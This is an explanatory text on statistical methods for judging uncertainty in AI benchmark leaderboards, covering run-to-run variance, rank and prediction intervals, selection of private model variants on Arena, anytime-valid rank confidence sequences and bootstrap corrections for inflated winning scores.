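A model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, because it usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in each of 12 configurations. Within a configuration, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation across runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a reported improvement of two or three points could easily be chance.

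Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, and one configuration's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Small rounding differences in the computation can change a single word, and the agent may then take a different route through the task. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

Scores on smaller benchmarks vary more between runs. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of tool use, scored between 57.9% and 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. An AI judge that rewrites its marking criteria on each run contributed to this variation. If tasks succeeded or failed independently, the standard deviation could be at most about 4.7 points. The excess may be due to chance or to changes that affect many tasks in the same run. In three runs on the same programming contest problems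 in *When Elo Lies* (2026), one model's average rating was 1832, then 1503, then 1483.

Variation between runs can reverse the order of two models. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each configuration 30 times and compared two neighbouring models on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The better model won 88% of the runs, so a single run of each would have reversed or tied them about one time in eight. Across their benchmarks, differences between whole runs explained only 0.6% of the variation in models' results, but another 26.7% had no identified source and would include random changes in the answers to individual questions.

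Some variation between runs comes from the testing equipment. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, adjusted the time, processor and memory limits, and its developers report fewer timeouts and errors as a result.

### What extra runs can and cannot reduce

More runs average out run variation but leave the selection of questions unchanged. If each of N questions gets R runs, the variance of a score is

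Var(score) = (b + w/R) / N

where b is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and w is the average variance between runs on the same question. Someone who cares only about these N questions can drop b. Someone who wants to generalise to new questions cannot, however large R becomes.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimated the variation from the choice of problems and from repeated runs for 16 models on 99 programming problems with five runs each. Treating the 495 results per model as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the same 99 problems. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models could not be separated, and all but one of the rank intervals spanned two to four places. Even unlimited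 runs would have narrowed the score intervals by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most, because on about 80% of problems a model passed all five runs or failed all five.

Wang found, by contrast, that averaging over runs often helps a lot. On HumanEval, when the comparison is paired, it lowers the gap that two models need for significance from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. Much of the disagreement arises because Zhou and colleagues' limits apply to single scores, while Wang's results concern differences between scores. Suppose that two models each have b = 0.15 and w = 0.05, and that their chances of success have a correlation of 0.9 across questions. Most of the question variation cancels in the difference, leaving 2 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.03. The two models' runs are independent, so their run variation adds up to 2 × 0.05, or 0.10. Averaging five runs per question then reduces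 the standard error of each score by 11% and the standard error of the difference by 38%.

Temperature also affects how much of the uncertainty comes from variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 where the model allowed it. Wang found that variation between runs tends to be the larger part of the variation in paired differences at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, but that variation between questions was larger on one benchmark at 0.2. A publisher can measure both kinds of variation from two or three runs per question before paying for more.

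Some researchers calculate error bars only from the spread of repeated runs. Wang objects that these leave out the variation from the selection of questions. A model that gave identical answers every time would have error bars of zero width, even on a ten-question benchmark.

### Predicting a rank on a new task

Someone choosing a model for a new task may want to know where it would rank on that task, not where it ranks on average. Neuhof and Benjamini give a two-level method for this in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*. At the first level, they build a rank interval for the model on each of N known tasks by counting significant differences, with an error rate α₁ per task. At the second level, they combine the endpoints:

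1. Sort the model's N best ranks from smallest to largest, and do the same for its N worst ranks.
2. Choose a second error rate, α₂, and calculate k = ⌊(N + 1)α₂/2⌋ and K = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α₂/2)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding down and rounding up.
3. Take the k-th smallest best rank and the K-th smallest worst rank as the endpoints of the prediction interval.

The interval contains the model's true rank on a new task with probability at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). The proof uses the argument behind conformal methods, which relies on exchangeability. This holds if the new task comes from the same population as the known ones and all the draws are independent. If someone also built a rank interval for the new task, the best rank in that interval would be equally likely to fall at any position among the N + 1 best ranks. The chance that it falls below the k-th smallest known value is at most k/(N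 + 1), which is at most α₂/2. The same bound applies to the worst rank at the other end. Adding the chance α₁ that the new task's own interval misses the true rank bounds the total chance of a miss at α₁ + α₂.

Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to TabArena, a leaderboard of 44 machine-learning models that make predictions from tables of data. Each of its 51 datasets counts as a task. They set α₁ to 0.05 and α₂ to 0.5, so k is 13 and K is 39. The guarantee is therefore 45%, far below the usual 95%. The intervals may do better in practice. In simulations without ties or correlated models, intervals with α₂ at 0.5 had average coverage between 73% and 99%.

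A 95% guarantee would make the intervals much wider. With α₁ at 0.01 and α₂ at 0.04, k is 1 and K is 51, so each interval would run from the model's best rank on any dataset to its worst rank on any dataset.

The results still differ from TabArena's ranking, which uses Elo ratings calculated across all the datasets. One version of k-nearest neighbours, a simple method that predicts from the most similar rows, has a higher Elo rating than five other models, but the prediction intervals place all versions of the method among the worst on new datasets. CatBoost and RealMLP, two of the leading models, have identical prediction intervals for different reasons. CatBoost's rank is uncertain on most individual datasets, while RealMLP's is precise on some and uncertain on others.

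Both levels rest on assumptions that TabArena may not meet. A user's dataset may not resemble the 51 selected for TabArena. Within each dataset, the 9 or 30 scores come from repeated splits of the same rows, so they are not independent and the first-level intervals may be too narrow.

### Average rank and rank on a new task

A prediction interval covers a model's rank on a single new task, whereas the subject-based intervals for MMLU concern the order of the models' average scores over a population of subjects. Suppose a model ranks first on half of all tasks and ninth on the other half. Its average rank is 5, and results from 51 tasks would give a 95% confidence interval for that average of about 3.9 to 6.1. With 5,100 tasks, the interval would narrow to about 4.9 to 5.1. A useful prediction interval would still run from 1 to 9, because the model ranks either first or ninth on every task.

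A buyer can reduce the variation between tasks by using only those that resemble the intended work. Neuhof and Benjamini did this with 18 tree-based models and TabArena's 13 regression datasets, on which the models predict a number, and three families of models clearly led. Using fewer datasets weakens the guarantee, because the method gives an informative interval only when α₂ is at least 2/(N + 1). With 13 datasets that minimum is about 14%, so no settings can guarantee even 90% coverage without allowing every rank from 1 to 18.

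## Errors from selecting a winner and checking repeatedly

The intervals described so far keep their stated error rates only if someone chooses the models, the comparisons and the amount of data before seeing any scores. Leaderboards rarely meet this condition, because readers look at whichever model came top, developers may publish the best of several versions, and evaluators may stop collecting results once the order looks clear. These choices favour lucky scores, so a 95% interval can be wrong much more than 5% of the time.

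### Finding the models that could be best

Suppose five models are equally good and their scores are independent. Each 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true score. The winner has the highest interval, so its interval is too high whenever any of the five is. The probability of this is 1 − 0.975⁵, or 12%. It rises to 40% for 20 equal models and 92% for 100. When models answer the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the effect is smaller but still present.

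Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use a bootstrap to correct the winner's inflated score. A buyer may also want to know which other models could be the best. Multiple Comparisons with the Best, a method that the statistician Jason Hsu developed in the 1980s, gives a set of models that contains the truly best one with 95% probability. With question-by-question results, an analyst can apply it as follows:

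1. Take one model as the candidate. Calculate every other model's lead over it and the paired standard error of each lead.
2. Redraw the questions with replacement thousands of times, using the same redrawn questions for every model. In each redraw, subtract the observed lead from the redrawn lead, divide by the standard error, and record the largest result among the other models. The 95th percentile of these maximums is the critical value.
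3. Drop the candidate if any model's observed lead over it, in standard errors, exceeds the critical value. Otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat for every model. The models that remain form the set.

The set leaves out the truly best model only if another model outscores it by more than the critical value. Such a lead would have to come from chance, and the critical value limits the probability of that to about 5%. Mistakes about other candidates cannot remove the best model, so the analyst can test every candidate without a further correction. If several models tie for best, each has at least about a 95% chance of being in the set, but the chance that the set includes all of them can be lower.

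In the five-model example, the critical value is about 2.16 if the scores have similar variances and correlations, compared with 2.73 for a method that covers all ten pairs. A leads D by 2.9 standard errors and B leads D by 2.7, so either lead is enough to drop D. E is much further behind, so it is dropped too. This leaves A, B and C, the same three candidates as under the 20-test procedure.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) applies a paired-bootstrap version of Multiple Comparisons with the Best to data calibrated to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. When the prompts were redrawn, the top-scoring model was truly the best only 0–58% of the time. The method's sets of possible best models contained the true best at least 95% of the time, but they held between 8 and 35 models. The top rank was also unstable in a simulation of Arena-style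 votes.

These results show that first place is weak evidence of being the best when many models are close, but the winners may still be good choices. If 35 models were almost equally good, a random pick would find the best one only about 3% of the time, but a buyer who picked another would lose very little. To find out how much worse a wrong choice could be, the buyer needs intervals for the gaps between the models as well as the list of candidates.

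### The gain from publishing the best of several versions

Selection can also happen before a score reaches the leaderboard. Suppose a developer tests k versions of a model, all with the same true score μ, and publishes only the highest result. Each measured score is μ + σZ, where σ is the standard error and Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. If the draws are independent, the expected published score is μ + σmₖ, where mₖ is the expected maximum of k draws.

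For two versions, the larger of Z₁ and Z₂ equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average has a mean of zero. The difference Z₁ − Z₂ has a variance of 2, so its average size is 2/√π, and half of that gives m₂ = 1/√π, or 0.56. For any k, the probability that all the draws fall below x is Φ(x)ᵏ, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and its mean is

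mₖ = ∫ x · k φ(x) Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the normal density. This value grows slowly and never exceeds √(2 ln k).

Versions of one model tend to succeed on the same questions, so their scores are correlated. If each pair of versions has a correlation of ρ, part of the luck is common to all of them and cannot help the developer choose. The rest is separate for each version and has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). The expected gain is therefore

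gain = σ √(1 − ρ) mₖ

With a standard error of 1.82 points, as for model A, the formula gives these gains:

| Versions tested | mₖ | Gain if independent (points) | Gain if ρ = 0.56 | Gain if ρ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

All of this gain is luck, because the versions are equally good. A leads C by 1.8 points, and a developer could expect to produce a lead that large by testing ten equally good versions with a correlation of 0.56. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain comes from finding a better model.

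### Private testing on Arena

The number of versions in the table's last row comes from a real case. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena in the three months before it released Llama 4. Google had ten private variants over the same period. Arena did not require developers to publish the score of every variant they tested. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

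The study is inconsistent about how much this practice can raise a rating. Its summary of findings reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from 20. By the formula above, the 100-point gain would require a standard deviation of about 65 points between the variants' scores, and the 50-point gain about 27. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary variance, and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

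Arena's figure is plausible if luck is the only source of the gain. For a model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, the standard error is about 6 points on Arena's scale. Multiplying by m₅₀ (2.25) gives an expected gain of about 14 points. But Singh and colleagues let their variants differ in true skill, so their simulated gains include real differences in quality. Arena regards helping developers find their best model as a benefit of testing. Singh and colleagues object that a developer with many private tests can outrank one that has stronger models on average but submits only one.

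Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with intervals extending about 20 points on either side. Arena replied, correctly, that the intervals overlap and the difference is within the expected noise. The gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, and two identical copies with intervals this wide would differ by about 12 points on average. Even so, four other models scored between the copies, so a list ordered by score alone would put them five places apart. A second test used two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097 with nine models between them. Because these versions were different, that gap could reflect either quality or luck.

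Arena argues that the selection bias disappears as users cast new votes. If a rating pools n₀ votes from private testing with n₁ later votes, roughly n₀/(n₀ + n₁) of the original bias remains. When more than ten models had been in private testing at the same time, Arena planned to mark a model's score as "provisional" until it had another 2,000 votes. If the model already had 2,000 votes from testing, about half of the bias would remain when Arena removed the label. Leaving the test votes out of the public rating would remove the bias immediately.

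### Copies on the public leaderboard

A developer can benefit from luck even without private tests. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses developers who openly enter several copies of one model and care about the rank of the highest. Each copy receives its own votes, which gives the developer another chance to rank first by luck. If n developers have equally good models and one enters k copies while the others enter one each, that developer comes first with probability k/(k + n − 1). With ten developers, entering five copies raises the probability from 10% to 36%.

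A new copy also competes with every other model, which changes all the ratings slightly. Hays and colleagues prove that this second effect becomes small as the number of votes per pair grows. With enough models and votes, an extra copy therefore helps the developer whenever the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first on a leaderboard the developer cares about.

A simulation of new votes, using Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 as the true strengths, estimated the gain in places. A single copy moved some models up by seven places or more. The gains were larger in categories with 30 or fewer votes per pair, such as coding, and went mainly to models whose scores were close to those of many other models. The simulation ranked models by estimated score without allowing ties, so a gain of seven places may not be statistically significant.

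Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each developer ranks its own models. The platform then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the developer's higher-ranked entries. If a developer submits two copies of a model, the first keeps its score and the second cannot exceed it, so the developer has almost no more chance of winning than with one copy. The platform does not need to detect copies. The rule can distort the order if a developer ranks its own models wrongly, so Hays and colleagues also describe a version that applies the cap only between models with overlapping score intervals.

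### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tested or how closely the variants' scores are correlated. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a published lead over a particular rival stopped being statistically significant.

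Yang and Chen assume that every variant is exactly as good as the rival, because among cases where no variant is truly better, this is the one where luck is most likely to produce a large lead. They scale scores to have a variance of 1. Each variant's lead then has a part G that is common to all the variants, including the rival's own luck, and a separate part with variance 1 − ρ. For a given G, the probability that all k leads stay at or below m is Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))ᵏ. Subtracting this from 1 and averaging over G gives the probability that luck produces a lead larger than m. For each value of ρ, they find the largest k that keeps this probability at or below 5%. Since ρ is unknown, they report a curve showing this k for each assumed minimum correlation.

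The right correlation to use depends on how the leaderboard calculates its scores. Yang and Chen tested five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model on two equally weighted benchmarks, MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems). The correlation was about 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but only 0.46 between the versions' overall scores, because GSM8K's smaller sample contributed 91% of the sampling variance and the versions differed more on it. An analyst who used 0.90 would underestimate the expected gain from selection by more than half. Treating MMLU's subjects rather than its questions as the sampling unit raised the correlation between overall scores to 0.92.

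Yang and Chen then audited the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. They tested each model's lead over the next one in the ranking, which gave 394 leads among 395 models. The median z-score was 0.17, and 391 of the leads were not significant even without a correction for hidden variants, so hidden selection could affect the conclusion for only the other three.

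The first-placed model's lead had a z-score of 2.61. If every pair of hidden variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, this lead would remain significant after correcting for up to 17 variants. For it to remain significant with 27 variants, the correlation would have to be at least 0.69, or at least 0.85 after allowing for selection in the quantities that Yang and Chen estimated from the winner's results. Nobody can determine that correlation from the winner's public results. On the second version of the leaderboard, a lead with a z-score of 3.01 remained significant under every correction Yang and Chen applied for 27 variants, assuming a minimum correlation of 0.56.

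The figure of 27 comes from Arena, and the audit provides no evidence that anyone tested hidden variants for the Open LLM Leaderboard. The method also assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants in advance, so it does not cover using benchmark results to design the next variant, a practice that could raise the score further. A leaderboard could reduce the uncertainty by asking developers for the number of variants and a record of how they chose them, or by testing the selected model on fresh questions.

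### Checking results as they arrive

Repeated checks create the same kind of error, because each one is another chance for luck to produce a significant result. If two models are tied and an evaluator tests them at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of questions, the probability of at least one false finding is about 19%. *CELEUS*, by Zhou, Ye and colleagues, points out that the problem also affects intervals for a single model's score.

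Khosravi and Huo measured the effect on rank intervals by simulating six equally good models on 2,000 questions. They recalculated the intervals at 200 evenly spaced points, using Holm's correction at the 5% level. Intervals based on the exact McNemar test were wrong at least once in 30% of runs, and those based on the paired z-test in 51%. With only one planned check, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%, so the repeated checks caused the increase. When the closest models were 0.4 percentage points apart instead of tied, the rates over 200 checks fell to 4.6% and 11.7%.

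One solution is to schedule the checks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of sequential testing to end benchmark evaluations early. Khosravi and Huo's rank confidence sequences don't need a schedule. They give each model a set of possible ranks, and all the sets are correct at every check with at least 95% probability. In the simulation with six tied models, at least one set was wrong at some point in 1.6% of runs.

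### Rank confidence sequences

The method starts with an imaginary bet on each ordered pair of models. To test whether A is better than D, a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets a fixed fraction λ of the current total on A for each question. The total is multiplied by 1 + λ if only A is right, by 1 − λ if only D is right, and otherwise stays the same. The best fraction depends on the unknown gap between the two models, so Khosravi and Huo average the totals of five gamblers, who bet 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50%. They call this average the pair's wealth.

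If A is no better than D, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth can never exceed 1. Suppose the gamblers stop as soon as their wealth reaches 20, which happens with probability p. Their expected wealth when they stop is at least 20p but cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 5%. This bound, an instance of Ville's inequality, means an evaluator can check the wealth after every question and still have at most a 5% chance of ever seeing it reach 20 by luck. Statisticians call a process with this property an e-process.

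The next step combines the claims about pairs of models to test an ordering of all the models, with ties allowed. If the ordering is correct, the claims that contradict it are false and their wealths should stay small. For example, the ordering "A above B above C" contradicts the claims that B beats A, C beats A and C beats B. Khosravi and Huo average these three wealths and permanently discard the ordering if the average ever reaches 20. The average still has an expected value of at most 1, however closely the models' results are related, so Ville's inequality applies to it too.

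The evaluator then reports only what is true in all the remaining orderings. If A ranks above C in every one, the evaluator reports that A is better than C. A's possible ranks are those it holds in at least one remaining ordering. A report can be wrong only if the evaluator has discarded the true ordering, which happens with probability at most 5%. There is only one true ordering, so the evaluator doesn't need to correct further for the number of orderings tested.

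That number grows quickly, from 13 orderings for three models to 545,835 for eight. For larger tables, Khosravi and Huo use a shortcut. For M models, it accepts every pair whose wealth reaches M(M − 1)/0.05, and it may accept others. This threshold is 7,600 for 20 models and about 3.1 million for 395. The higher threshold requires less extra data than its size suggests, because wealth grows exponentially when one model is clearly better.

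On a small benchmark, the guarantee can still require more evidence than the results provide. On the 53–27 split between A and D in the five-model example, the five gamblers betting on A finish with an average of about 19 units. A single comparison chosen in advance would need 20, and the shortcut for five models needs 400. A single paired test on the same results separated A from D even after Holm's correction.

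### Results for 395 models

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on the 395 models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard. They revealed each benchmark's questions in 50 random orders and checked the ranking after every 1% of the questions. The table shows the share of model pairs separated after half the questions, counting only pairs with different scores on the full benchmark. The last column gives the results of Holm's correction with a paired z-test.

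| Benchmark | Questions | Top 20 models | All 395 models | All 395 models, Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 50% | 86% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 49% | 77% | 74% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 22% | 78% | 75% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 2% | 26% | 17% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0% | 48% | 39% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 17% | 55% | 53% |

The method produced no false statements in the 300 runs with all 395 models. Most pairs in such a large group are far apart, so the results are compatible with Yang and Chen's finding that almost no model is significantly better than the one ranked just below it. Among the top 20 models, which are closer together, the method separated fewer than one pair on average when it used half of the ARC-Challenge questions.

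By the end of each benchmark, the method had separated at least 95% of the pairs, while Holm's correction had separated between 34% and 88%. This gap exaggerates the method's advantage because Khosravi and Huo were estimating the models' order on the benchmark's own questions, which is known once the models have answered them all. Their calculation accounts for how few questions remain, whereas Holm's correction treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. The comparison is fairer in the first half of each benchmark. After a quarter of the questions, the fixed-sample methods were ahead by up to eight percentage points among the top 20 models.

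Being able to stop at any time can save a lot of computation. To find the top three models on MMLU, Khosravi and Huo stopped testing each model once it was clear whether it belonged in that group. This used 6.2% of the answers a full evaluation would need. On the other benchmarks the share was as high as 47%, and it sometimes remained unclear whether a few models near third place were in the top three.

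### Limits of continuous checking

The guarantee requires a fixed list of models, so it does not cover a leaderboard that adds new ones during the evaluation. For a fixed benchmark, the evaluator must also reveal the questions in a random order and cannot choose the next question based on earlier results. If the questions are a sample from a larger population, the method may never detect a very small gap with its default stakes. For two models that differ on 16% of questions, the true gap must be more than about 0.24 percentage points. Khosravi and Huo also note that the method does not correct for the selection of variants before publication, so a leaderboard could report valid ranks at every check for models that developers had chosen because of lucky private results.

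Evaluators may also check a leaderboard after each complete run of the same benchmark. Gao, Zhang and colleagues developed a betting method for this case in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026). They ran ten models 20 times on GSM8K, and in nine of the runs the order differed from the order based on all 20. All the reversals involved three closely matched models. Their method separated 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs. The findings apply only to the questions in the benchmark, and the method requires independent runs, so a shared cache could invalidate it.

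Head-to-head votes need a different method, because the platform compares only two models at a time and may choose the next pair based on earlier votes. In *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026) build an e-process for each pair and use a tournament to direct votes towards comparisons that remain uncertain. Their error guarantee holds whenever the platform stops collecting votes. According to Khosravi and Huo, the method applies a Bonferroni correction to all the ordered pairs and then infers further rankings, so that if A beats B and B beats C, it also ranks A above C. Voters' preferences can be circular, with C usually beating A, and the inferred rankings are valid only if that does not happen.

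## Bootstrap rank distributions and inflated winning scores

The method for finding possible winners redraws a benchmark's questions to set a critical value. From the same redraws, one can also count how often each model takes each rank and estimate how much luck adds to the winning score. Both calculations need only the question-by-question results, but the ordinary version of each is inaccurate when models are nearly tied.

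### Redrawing the questions

For a benchmark of N questions, the procedure is:

1. Draw N questions at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep every model's result on each drawn question.
2. Recalculate all the scores on the drawn questions and rank the models. If q models tie, give each of them a 1/q share of each tied rank.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
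4. For each model, work out the share of redraws in which it took each rank.

These shares are the model's rank distribution. In the five-model example, if the gaps among A, B, C and D have paired standard errors of about 1.8 points, the distributions are roughly as follows:

| Model | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54% | 34% | 12% | <1% | 0% |
| B | 38% | 44% | 18% | <1% | 0% |
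| C | 8% | 22% | 67% | 3% | 0% |
| D | <1% | <1% | 3% | 97% | <1% |
| E | 0% | 0% | 0% | <1% | >99% |

Cutting 2.5% from each end of a row gives a rank interval. For each of the five models, this interval matches the one from the paired tests when they are used to rank one model at a time.

The first step keeps the comparison paired by using the same redrawn questions for every model. If an analyst redrew the questions separately for each model, D would outscore A in about 2.6% of redraws instead of 0.2%, and the order would look less certain than it is.

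Separate redraws are appropriate when the data are separate, as with hospitals that treat different patients. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, also defend them for some genetic studies that rank thousands of genes using 20 to 200 people, even though the genes' measurements are related. A shared redraw uses the same people for every gene, so knowing who was drawn for one gene reveals who was drawn for the others, which invalidates calculations that condition on one gene's results. Benchmark rankings rarely need such calculations, and separate redraws would lose the benefit of pairing.

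### What a share of redraws means

A comes first in 54% of redraws. This figure estimates how often A would win on new questions if the true scores equaled the observed ones, not the probability that A is the best model. The redraws come from the observed results, so the redrawn scores vary around the observed scores rather than the true ones. If A scored above its true score by chance on the original 500 questions, every redraw is taken from those inflated results.

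The share approximates the probability that a model is best for someone who considered every combination of true scores equally likely before seeing any results. Few people would start with that belief about a long list of similar models, because it implies that the top score is no more likely to be lucky than any other.

The share of redraws in which a model leads can be misleading, for example when two models are exactly tied. Let z be the first model's observed lead in standard errors. A redraw adds fresh noise of the same size, so the first model leads in a share Φ(z) of redraws, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Because the models are tied, z has a standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%. On average, the model ahead on the original questions leads in 75% of redraws, though it would lead on only 50% of fresh benchmarks.

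### Why more questions don't fix ties

None of the figures in that example depend on N. For most statistics, such as a single model's average score, the bootstrap becomes accurate as the sample grows, because a small error in the observed average shifts the redraws only slightly. Ranks behave differently because they jump when the gap between two models crosses zero. How often the two models swap ranks in the redraws depends on the size of the observed gap relative to the noise. More questions shrink the error in the observed gap, but they shrink the noise in the redraws at the same rate, so the ratio of the two stays the same.

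Hall and Miller prove that, for any fixed number of models, the ordinary bootstrap's estimate of a rank distribution does not converge when some of the models are tied. The estimate continues to depend on chance variation in the original sample. In many cases the redraws still correctly identify which ranks are possible, but the probabilities they give those ranks are wrong.

The simulations in which Neuhof and Benjamini checked their test-based rank intervals also included the ordinary bootstrap. They covered 10 or 30 models and stated confidence levels of 90% to 98%:

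| Rank intervals | Coverage without ties | Coverage with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Pairwise tests with Holm's correction | 99.9% | 98.4% |

More data barely improved the bootstrap's coverage. With 30 uncorrelated models, some ties and a stated level of 95%, coverage was about 57% with 10 observations per model and 57–58% with 200. The tests avoid this problem because they rank one model above another only when the evidence is strong, and otherwise allow either order.

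Part of the shortfall arises because an interval must contain every rank that tied models share. If 30 models were all tied, each would land at any given rank 3.3% of the time, so cutting 5% from each end of even the exact rank distribution would remove ranks 1 and 30. A rank distribution describes where a model would land on another benchmark of the same size, and its middle portion can exclude some of the ranks that tied models share.

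### Redrawing fewer questions

The usual remedy is the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which draws only m of the N questions each time. Smaller redraws are noisier, while the error in the observed gap stays the same. For two tied models, the share of redraws in which the first leads is then Φ(z√(m/N)), which approaches the correct 50% if m/N falls towards zero as the benchmark grows. Hall and Miller show that, under this condition, the method correctly estimates the rank distribution when the true scores are fixed, whether or not they are tied.

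This result does not specify m for a benchmark of 500 questions. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, rounded down, which gives 268. For two tied models, the observed leader then leads in about 70% of redraws on average, which is better than 75% but still far from 50%. With an exponent of 0.9, m/N falls very slowly, from 54% at 500 questions to 25% at a million.

Hall and Miller's theory suggests a much smaller m. The squared error of the estimated rank distribution is roughly C₁/m + C₂m/N, where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the data. This error is smallest at m = √(C₁N/C₂). If the constants were equal, the best redraw size for a 500-question benchmark would be about 22 questions, and the tied leader's average share would fall to about 57%.

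Small redraws also hide real differences. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true scores of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better model took first place in 96.9% of redraws of 268 tasks, but in only 80.8% of redraws of 41 tasks. The method cannot distinguish a near tie from an exact one. Hall and Miller note that it can fail when true gaps are about the same size as the noise, which is common at the top of a leaderboard.

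### Correcting the winning score

Economists call the inflation of a lucky winner's score the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. The report by Xu and colleagues on this effect, which they call RULER, estimates it from the same redraws:

correction at rank k = √(m/N) × average of (score in the redraw − score on the full benchmark)

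The redraw score and the full-benchmark score both belong to whichever model took rank k in that redraw. A model that wins a redraw usually scores higher there than on the full benchmark, and this excess resembles the luck in the original winner's score. Noise in a redraw of m questions is √(N/m) times the noise in the full benchmark of N questions, so the excess must be multiplied by √(m/N), which is 0.73 for 268 questions out of 500. Each place in the table gets its own correction, regardless of which model holds it.

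With two tied models, the average effect of m can be worked out exactly. Let s be the standard error of the gap between them. The winner's true inflation is half the average size of the gap, or s/√(2π). If the observed gap is d, the formula gives a correction of s·φ(d√(m/N)/s), where φ is the normal density. This equals the true inflation only if d is zero, and is smaller otherwise. Averaging over the possible values of d gives

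share of the inflation removed = 1/√(1 + m/N)

The ordinary bootstrap, with m equal to N, therefore removes 71% of the inflation, redraws of 268 tasks remove 81%, and redraws of 41 remove 96%. Xu and colleagues simulated two nearly tied models, with true scores of 50% and 50.5%. Redraws of 268 tasks cut the average inflation from 1.23 points to 0.22, and redraws of 41 cut it from 1.26 to 0.05, in line with the formula.

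When the leader is well ahead, its score is barely inflated, and the correction is too large. In the simulation with scores of 50% and 60%, the true inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the average correction was 0.18 points with redraws of 268 and 0.82 points with redraws of 41.

Xu and colleagues also compared 11 exponents on simulated leaderboards. When the true scores spanned about two standard errors, every exponent from 0.4 to 0.9 gave an error within 8% of the lowest. Larger exponents did better when scores were widely spread, and smaller ones when all the models were tied. With 100 tied models, the error at 0.9 was about 50% above the minimum. An exponent of 0.9 is therefore reasonable for a typical leaderboard, but there is no special theoretical reason to choose it.

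### SWE-bench Verified

Xu and colleagues applied RULER to a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software tasks. The snapshot had 173 entries, each combining a language model with the agent software that runs it. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%, and the third solved two fewer tasks. The tied entries came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of redraws, and the third came first in 26.4%.

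Each leader's score is inflated by an estimated 0.90 points, and subtracting this lowers it to 78.3%. The 0.90 is the average of the corrections for first and second place, because the leaders are tied. The correction for first place alone is 1.12 points, and it would be 1.91 if the exponent were 0.4 instead of 0.9.

During 2025 the top score on the leaderboard rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.90 points. That estimate is for the 2026 leaders, however, and in the earlier contests the previous record holder's score was probably inflated too. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a new record only if their lead exceeds the estimated inflation. This threshold is low, because a one-point lead would exceed it but could easily be due to chance. By Wang's rule of thumb, a lead between two entries near 79%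 on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

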